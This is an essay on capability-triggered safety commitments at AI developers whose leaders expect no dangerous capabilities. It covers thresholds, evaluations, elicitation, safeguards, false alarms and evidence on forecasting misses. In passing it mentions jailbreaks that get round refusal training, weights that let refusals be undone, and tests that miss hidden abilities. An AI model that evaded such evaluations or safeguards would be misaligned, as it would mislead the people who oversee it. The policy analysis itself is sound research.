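# Capability-triggered safety commitments when a developer's leaders expect no dangerous capabilities

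## How if-then safety commitments work and which developers doubt they will need them

An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that, if a model has a specified capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or stop development or release. These capabilities could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. Developers usually publish their commitments in a single document, known generally as a safety framework. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

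Because an if-then commitment is conditional, a company can make one without expecting the condition ever to hold. A "doubting developer" here means one whose leaders expect, for whatever reason, that its models will not reach dangerous capabilities. Anyone who has to draft or judge a commitment needs to know whether it still protects people when a doubting developer makes it.

### The parts of a commitment

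Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea early on in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He wrote his own example instead of taking one from a company's policy, so that no company's commercial or legal aims would obscure it.

It begins with the threat that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing far more people to produce and use them. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis, and wrote in 2024 that even the best models of the time probably could not fill that role.

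A capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A model crosses one such tripwire when its interactive advice would give a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Then someone has to find out whether a given model is there, which is harder than it sounds. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The ideal one would be an experiment. Recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant training. Give them some money, some time, basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. Give a control group everything except the model. The gap between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift: how much it improves a person's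 chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. Nobody can run this experiment, for obvious reasons, so Karnofsky lists substitutes:

- Participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. This is expensive and slow.
- A human expert on a chat line plays the part of a future model. Researchers see where novices get stuck, and can turn the transcripts into automated questions for real models.
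- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. In 2024 simple tests of this sort were the usual choice.

The simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to give much useful advice on weapons, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Scores can also be misleading. A model might fail a test but succeed later with better prompts, more tools or extra training, so testers have to work to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. A model might also pass by reciting answers from its training data.

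The "then" part of the example has two safeguards. First, the developer may release the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get the advice. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round the refusals with particular patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Second, the developer may store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. This second safeguard most restricts developers who release open weights, meaning parameters published for download, which nobody can recall. Once a model is over the threshold, publishing its weights breaks the commitment.

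The last part is the halt, under which a developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that the developer would probably have to pause development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. A commitment can also include a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once tests suggest that the capability is near.

The "then" part takes effect when the developer, or someone else with the authority, declares that the model has reached the threshold. This declaration is called the trigger. A test score does not count as a trigger.

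### From one policy to a legal duty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the concept of if-then safety commitments in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce frameworks by a summit in France the next year. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories were therefore missing from METR's list.

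The twelve frameworks also differ in content. METR looked for nine elements in each and found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A framework needs a threshold to supply the "if" and a halt to fall back on when the safeguards are not ready. On that reading, about half of the twelve are if-then commitments in Karnofsky's full sense.

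The number has probably grown since, because the largest developers are no longer entirely free to choose whether to have a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one, and to describe in it how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. How well these duties can be enforced is a separate question. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

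### Four kinds of doubt

Karnofsky presented if-then commitments partly as a compromise. People who expect the weapons-adviser capability soon would get important safeguards soon. People who expect it late or never could also sign, since for them the commitment would "amount to little beyond running evaluations". These doubters have different reasons. Some think the present technique will not produce the capability, and some think their own company is too far behind. Others expect the capability to arrive but do little harm, or regard the whole class of risk as speculative.

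Yann LeCun is the best-known doubter of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and spent twelve years at Meta before leaving around the end of 2025 to co-found AMI Labs. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he explained why he considers these models a detour. They learn by predicting the next word, which is tractable, but predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. He argued that this is why machines still cannot do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do". AMI Labs is instead working on systems that learn an abstract representation of a scene and make their predictions there, discarding the unpredictable detail.

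Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument only partly weakens the case for capability thresholds. He grants that these models can pass the bar exam and write code, and Karnofsky's weapons adviser works largely by talking. The argument has some force for weapons, because laboratory work is physical and one of Karnofsky's suggested tests is whether a model can diagnose a problem from a photo of someone's half-finished project. It has almost none for cyberattacks. The argument also covers only one technique, and LeCun is building a rival that he hopes will suit power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing. If it works, AMI Labs will have its own reasons to want a threshold.

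LeCun also did not speak for all of Meta. By his account, reported in French Tech Journal, Meta's AI organisation turned in 2025 to catching up on language models. The people driving the change were convinced that scaling up such models leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, a belief LeCun publicly rejected. Meta's framework is one of the six with all of METR's elements. A famous sceptic on the staff is therefore weak evidence that a company is a doubting developer, because the beliefs that count are those of the people who set the thresholds and order the tests.

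Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, doubts AGI in a different way. In April 2024 he said, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI", as reported by Hogg (2024) in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*. In a June 2026 CNBC interview, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), he again played down the concept and turned to practical value. Doubting AGI does not necessarily mean doubting dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's tripwire does not mention AGI, and a developer could reasonably think AGI is a muddled idea and still expect its next model to be very good at breaking into computers.

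A company's doubt that it will need commitments is easier to defend when it rests on being too far behind, at least for a while. METR takes this case seriously enough to have drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. But a company that stays one year behind the leaders will, in a year, be roughly where they are now. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that no model was near the tripwire. By December 2025, METR could quote OpenAI's judgment that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

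Public statements by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, contradict this doubt, though outsiders might expect Mistral to share it. In October 2026, the week Mistral launched its Large 4 model, he told the radio station France Inter that the company was only months from catching the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). A week later he published an essay that called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Constantin (2026) reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Mensch is raising capital, which gives him reasons to talk this way, so his claim should be treated with some caution. But a company that says it is only months behind cannot justify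 skipping the tests by saying it is too far from the frontier.

Mensch has come close to saying that the capability will come but do little harm, though not in those words. In 2023, Mistral's first model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which rival models refused to do. "It was not a mistake," he said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared the models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and placed responsibility for safe distribution on whoever builds the application.

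By 2026 Mensch was describing much stronger capabilities. On 12 May he testified before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that models can now orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, and that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He argued on sovereignty grounds that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code. In September he told CNBC that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral nonetheless has no plans to slow down, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

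Mensch does not doubt models' cyber capability, but he seems to doubt that it is a reason to hold anything back. No test of the model can settle that, because he and his opponents expect the same score. They disagree about how much harm follows from the capability, and a drafter will face that disagreement when wording the threshold.

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, gave the plainest corporate statement of doubt about the whole class of risk when it announced its framework in February 2025: "We are not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). According to METR, the framework has no capability thresholds. Cohere focuses instead on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". This is sensible for much of its business, since banks and hospitals have real data to lose today. But it leaves a gap for catastrophes, because the first observed case could be the catastrophe itself. A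 risk found by a dangerous-capability evaluation could count as "measured", but a company that sets speculative risks aside has little reason to run the evaluation.

Mensch made a similar argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Those extreme risks are still science fiction," he said in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, an interview with Le Monde and France Inter, and he called the warnings "mostly distraction tactics". He argued that the real risk in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote. A framework can cover that risk too, and some of those METR studied, including Google DeepMind's, address persuasion or manipulation. A leader who dismisses the biological threshold may want a strict one for political influence, so it is better to ask about each threshold separately than to ask whether a company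 doubts the risks in general.

Much of what these leaders say in public is about their rivals' motives rather than any capability. In June 2026, Mensch spoke of a "marketing of fear" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". LeCun told Axios in the spring that people should not listen to chief executives, because they gain from making their own products seem powerful. He called AI "just another set of tools". He was speaking mainly about job losses, though he also complained that talk of human extinction was depressing students (Angelo, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, 2026).

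Even if all of this is true, the thresholds could still be close, because a rival can exaggerate a danger for profit and still be right that it exists. A leader who dismisses every warning as marketing will also discount the test results that rivals publish. For a developer some months behind, those results are the easiest way to get an early sign of what its own next model may be able to do.

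## Why a trigger should work without belief, and where belief gets in

A leader who thinks every warning about AI is marketing can still sign an if-then commitment in good faith. The compromise that Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment depends on that. Believers and doubters need to agree only that certain situations would require certain safeguards.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the case for the idea both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. It argues that if companies let test results decide, development should halt where dangerous capabilities appear and continue where the worries were overblown. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR said that much of the debate over AI policy comes down to how fast people expect AI to improve,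 and that it can turn into an exchange of intuitions. Testing an actual model gives both sides evidence to examine instead.

A drafter should start from this argument, which is sound but does not cover every doubter. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not the doctor expects a fever, and a company that thinks a capability is decades away loses little by promising what it will do when the capability arrives. But someone with Mensch's view of cyberattacks expects the capability to arrive and rejects the promised response, so the promise looks burdensome from the first day.

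METR also attached a condition in brackets: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Much depends on this condition, and other things have to go right too.

### Five links between a dangerous model and its safeguards

Suppose a developer has built a model that really is dangerous. The commitment protects people only if all of the following then happen.

1. The threshold covers the capability. Leaders who cannot picture a capability tend to leave it out, or to set the level so high that it seems safely remote.
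2. Testing starts in time. A company that expects to find nothing has little reason to test early or often.
3. The test draws the capability out. Elicitation takes skilled people and patience, and a team that thinks of the test as a formality will probably stop at the first low score.
4. The leaders accept the result. They can also call it a fluke, or ask for another study.
5. The developer applies the safeguards. These take a long time to build. Karnofsky hoped that companies would forecast when the capability was due and hire accordingly, but a company whose forecast is "never" will hire nobody.

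METR's list of what a good policy needs is similar to this one. It consists of limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It has no separate entry for accepting the result, though accountability should help with that.

The chance that the trigger puts safeguards in place, given a dangerous model, is the product of five conditional probabilities. Each assumes that the earlier links held:

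P(safeguards | dangerous model) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If each of the five links holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time, which is poor for a commitment that would look sound at every step. If each link holds 70% of the time, the chain holds about 17% of the time, and making one link perfect raises that only to 24%. For the chain to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 98% of the time.

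All five parts of a trigger are quite likely to be weak at once, because the same few people in a company approve the thresholds, set the testing budget, read the results and decide what to build next. If they all believe the capability is not coming, that belief weakens all five parts. If the parts were unrelated, it would be bad luck for all five to be weak at the same time.

This can mislead anyone who judges a framework by how the industry usually behaves. If each link is 0.9 for half of all developers and 0.7 for the other half, the doubters, then the average link is 0.8, and multiplying five of those gives 0.33. The real figure for a doubting developer is 0.17, about half that. An assessor therefore has to ask about all five links together at the particular company.

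Expense, like disbelief, can weaken several links together. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare them reached. Anthropic's leaders take these risks seriously. If an expensive fifth link can put pressure on the fourth even there, it should do so more easily at a company whose leaders already think the result is wrong.

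The model is crude. Some safeguards will be in place anyway because customers or the law require them, a test of the next AI model may catch what the last test missed, and safeguards that are in place may still fail.

### What a positive test does to a sceptic

Even an honest leader who reasons perfectly can break the fourth link. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (these figures are also invented). One leader thinks that 2% of models like the new one are dangerous. Out of a thousand such models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, about 16%, would be dangerous, so after a positive result this leader still thinks the model is probably safe. A colleague who started at 50% would now think there is a 90% chance that the model is dangerous.

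| Belief before the test that the model is dangerous | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | about 16% | about 0.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by nine for both leaders. They still end up far apart because they started far apart. A negative result also leaves them with different estimates. The second leader still sees a one-in-ten chance of danger, which is a good reason to test again, while the first sees almost none.

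A framework can require the developer to declare the threshold reached whenever the score passes a fixed line. Either leader will then declare for a dangerous model 90% of the time, whatever they believed beforehand. Or the framework can require the developer to declare when its leaders judge that the model has probably reached the threshold. The 50% leader will then declare after every positive result, as under the score rule, but the 2% leader will never declare, because even a positive result raises their estimate only to 16%. For that leader p₄ is zero, and so is the whole product. With this test, the same is true for any leader who starts below 10%.

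More testing could persuade a sceptical leader. One who started at 2% would reach 62% after a second positive result and 94% after a third, provided the tests do not share the same flaws. But the same leader usually decides whether to pay for the second test.

If the decision must rest on the leaders' judgement, a drafter can at least ask them whether the chance of a dangerous capability exceeds a low threshold, since "probably" is too high a bar for a catastrophe. A leader who starts at 2% reaches 16% after a single positive result. At 16%, applying the safeguards makes sense whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about 6.4 times their cost, and most people would put a successful biological attack far above that. A rule that requires a declaration at, say, 5% would therefore bind this leader. It would not bind a leader who started at one in ten thousand, because the same result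 would raise that estimate only to 0.09%, where the harm would have to be more than 1,100 times the cost to justify the safeguards.

The score rule protects only the fourth link. People still choose the test, draw the line and decide how hard to work at elicitation. If a half-hearted effort catches 50% of dangerous models instead of 90%, a developer that follows the rule will be acting on a bad score. The rule also doesn't remove the 98 false alarms. If the 2% leader's estimate is correct, 84% of the flagged models are safe, and a leader who overrode every flag would usually be right.

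### What the commitment costs if the doubter is right

Karnofsky expected the promise to require little of such a sceptic beyond running the tests, but that depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Even if no model is ever dangerous, a developer whose test wrongly flags one safe model in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm across ten models. A buffer makes unneeded safeguards more likely. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

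The tests themselves look cheap next to the cost of a large model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules then under negotiation. For a model that cost about €61 million to develop, it allowed €362,500 for internal evaluations (five people for three months, at San Francisco salaries) and about €101,000 for external ones, together roughly 0.75% of the investment. The share falls to about 0.05% for a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, so the burden is heaviest for small developers. These are rough figures from an organisation that was arguing for stricter rules, and they predate the long agent tasks now common in testing.

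Agent tests vary widely in price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives an average of $13 per evaluation for the cheapest of its general benchmarks, and an estimate of about $20,000 for running one model, Claude Opus 4.1, on another, which the researchers decided not to do. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". The speaker also said that a capability quickly becomes much cheaper to run once somebody has reached it. Testing for it should therefore become cheaper too, which would help developers who trail the leaders.

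Time may be the larger burden. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that question-and-answer tests are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory studies. A doubter can quickly clear models that fail such tests, but clearing models that pass is harder. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Only a study of people working in a laboratory could show that, and METR's post says such studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

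Anthropic (2026) ran into the same problem. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer that doubts its model is dangerous may be right but unable to prove it before the launch date, and must then either delay the model or pay for safeguards it considers pointless.

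Some safeguards now cost so little that even a firm sceptic should not mind them much. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution in May 2025 and later reported that it had done so "at reasonable costs". These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The next version added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

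A safeguard can burden customers more than the developer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries diverted to a less capable model, including questions from people about their lab results. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August, after several weeks of work, Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85%, but professional biology research and drug development stayed blocked. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give real help to someone building a weapon, so it does not regard this as a false alarm. If it were one, the same patients and scientists would have lost the same help for nothing. Delays to medical research do real harm, which is much harder to price than computing power.

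A false alarm does far more harm to a developer that releases open weights, because the safeguard is to withhold the weights, which may be the whole product. Karnofsky accepted that some catastrophic risks might justify restrictions on a closed model without justifying the loss of an open one. This is the doubter's best argument for a different threshold, or for better evidence before the trigger fires, but it is a weak argument for skipping the tests, which cost about the same whether the weights are open or closed.

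### Is a weak trigger better than none?

A sharper criticism of these commitments comes from people who think the doubters are badly wrong. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025, and argues that the companies write as if they know things they have only estimated. The three wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but spoke only for themselves.

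To show this, they supplied the missing words. Where Google DeepMind referred to models that pose risks of severe harm, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". Where Meta described thresholds that prompt particular measures, they added that the measures would follow only if Meta's test results indicated that a model might have reached those thresholds. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but the frameworks tend to treat the result as the model's real ability. In the five-link model's terms, such a framework reads as though the first four links were certain.

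Collman and colleagues also found that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate a worrying result and overrule it if it proved to be a false positive, but gave it no comparable way to discover a false negative. This imbalance would matter under any leadership, but it particularly suits a developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities, because only worrying results get a second look.

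As a remedy, they want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it is running, the reliability of its safeguards, the rates of false positives and false negatives in its tests, and the risk it is willing to leave in place. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating probabilities. The three think that disaster on the scale of extinction is very likely if development continues, but the numbers would be useful even to people who disagree. They invited companies that think the danger is small to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it. A doubting developer would presumably publish very small figures. That would still be an improvement, because others could check a published figure of 2% against evidence and ask the developer's leader what result would change it, which they can't do if the leader keeps the estimate private. Anthropic has since replaced the policy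 they reviewed and now promises regular reports that assess the overall level of risk, which partly meets the complaint.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already answered the general criticism that these commitments lack rigour. He conceded that they are often vague and thinly justified. But he argued that rigorous commitments were not available, and that without the rough ones companies would most likely put off managing these risks until the science was clearer, which could take decades. He proposed that companies treat a commitment like an early version of a product, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so his family stood to gain from the approach he was defending. METR had called the policies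 "a clear improvement on the status quo" while publicly worrying about the quality of the tests.

The reply's arithmetic is hard to fault, since a trigger that works 17% of the time is better than none. But it is not better if people rely on it in place of something stronger. Suppose every company has signed a framework, so a government drops a rule that it would otherwise have passed and that would have worked 30% of the time. The public is then worse off. METR saw this danger and wrote that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation.

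Karnofsky's reply also assumes that the company wants to find the faults. Leaders who expect the trigger never to fire will see nothing wrong when it does not, whether the model is safe or the trigger has missed a dangerous capability. He suggested that critics should pay less attention to a framework's rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions it has listed as open. This is a useful check on a doubting developer, and outsiders can do it without access to the model.

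## How often developers and experts are surprised by new capabilities

A leader who puts the chance of a dangerous model at 2% is making a forecast, which deserves about as much trust as the accuracy of similar forecasts justifies. Company leaders have left almost no usable record of predicting dangerous capabilities in their own models. But experts and practised forecasters have often predicted what AI would be able to do by a given date, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the predictions were.

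A capability surprise is a capability that appears earlier or stronger than the developer or experts had forecast, or that someone finds only after release. If experts expected the capability later than it arrived, the developer will probably have no safeguards ready. If the developer did not expect its model to have the capability, its framework may contain no threshold for it. If users discover the capability after release, the developer can still add safeguards to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall open weights.

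### Experts who named too late a date

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that crowds' probabilities generally matched what happened across about a million resolved questions, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

AI progress has been harder to predict. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Four of these questions were about AI tests, and AI did better on all four than most participants expected.

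| What AI achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

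An event with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven, so one miss like this proves little. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give all four together a one-in-32,000 chance. They aren't independent, since general progress in AI drives them all, but a consistent forecaster still can't give all four together a higher chance than the least likely one, which here is 2.3%.

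The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about new inventions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Even so, a leader whose forecast for the next model falls well below the trend line should have a reason for it, because extending a line takes no expertise. Accuracy on these short-run questions had no clear relationship with people's views on long-run catastrophe, so misjudging benchmarks does not show that a leader or the leader's critics are wrong about extinction.

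Experts and forecasters made a more worrying error about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters. The participants estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models from Google and Anthropic now also outperform human experts on the test, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

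The median expert also put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for the year 2028, and at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. The 0.3% depended partly on the experts' forecast of when AI would do so, which turned out to be at least five years too late. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also had defences against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

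*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, weakens one possible explanation for these misses, that the panels contained too many sceptics. It analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI. As a group, they were much less sceptical than a developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

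The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test and underestimated it on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. This was very close to a trigger under the company's 2023 framework, which rated each kind of risk from low to critical. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many of the forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, and some had suspected that OpenAI would be reluctant to report an increase. The rating is imperfect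 evidence about capability because it also depends on the company's judgement, and a cautious company may raise it early. Still, the case is relevant to leaders who consider such a trigger a remote possibility, because even the enthusiasts' forecast was too low.

### Newer forecasts have aged even faster

The largest current effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

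In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one in 25 years. They put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

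Many of the experts who gave low figures did so because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Others doubted the technology. One specialist wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

LEAP's eighth survey wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and one of its year-end forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. Experts forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.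 That increase was about 84% of the growth the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

Even some expert forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, reported that the election forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. In mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters was beating the best bots by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but Cowen's estimate looks much closer than Silver's. The forecaster Robert de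 Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but changed his mind within a year in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

These cases can't show how often experts are wrong, because people write about bad misses more than accurate forecasts. They do suggest that when an expert says an AI system will not pass some test for five years, it could still pass within a year.

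### What developers did not expect from their own models

A developer knows things about its next model that outsiders do not, so its forecasts could be better. Forecasts of broad measures can be very good. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, for example, models had been getting worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

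Predicting a model's average performance is of limited use for if-then commitments, because their thresholds concern particular abilities, such as exploiting a software flaw. A developer can predict the average almost exactly without knowing whether the model will have one of those abilities.

A model can also gain a dangerous ability that its developer did not aim for. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This may not have surprised Anthropic, since a company can foresee a by-product. But its account weakens the common argument that a company building ordinary business tools has no need to worry about weapons, because any developer trying to make a better coding assistant is working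 on the same improvements. Mensch's claim that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Mythos also weakens that argument.

Developers rarely publish what they expected of a model before they trained it, so nobody can calculate from reports like these how often new capabilities surprise them. A developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities could fill this gap for its own models with little effort by writing down its expectations before training.

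Sometimes an ability stays hidden until the model is already in use. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) describes a test of a model that OpenAI already offered to customers. Putting the words "Let's think step by step" before the model's answers to a set of arithmetic problems raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model itself. Weak tests can miss an ability in this way, and so can good tests run before anyone has found the right technique.

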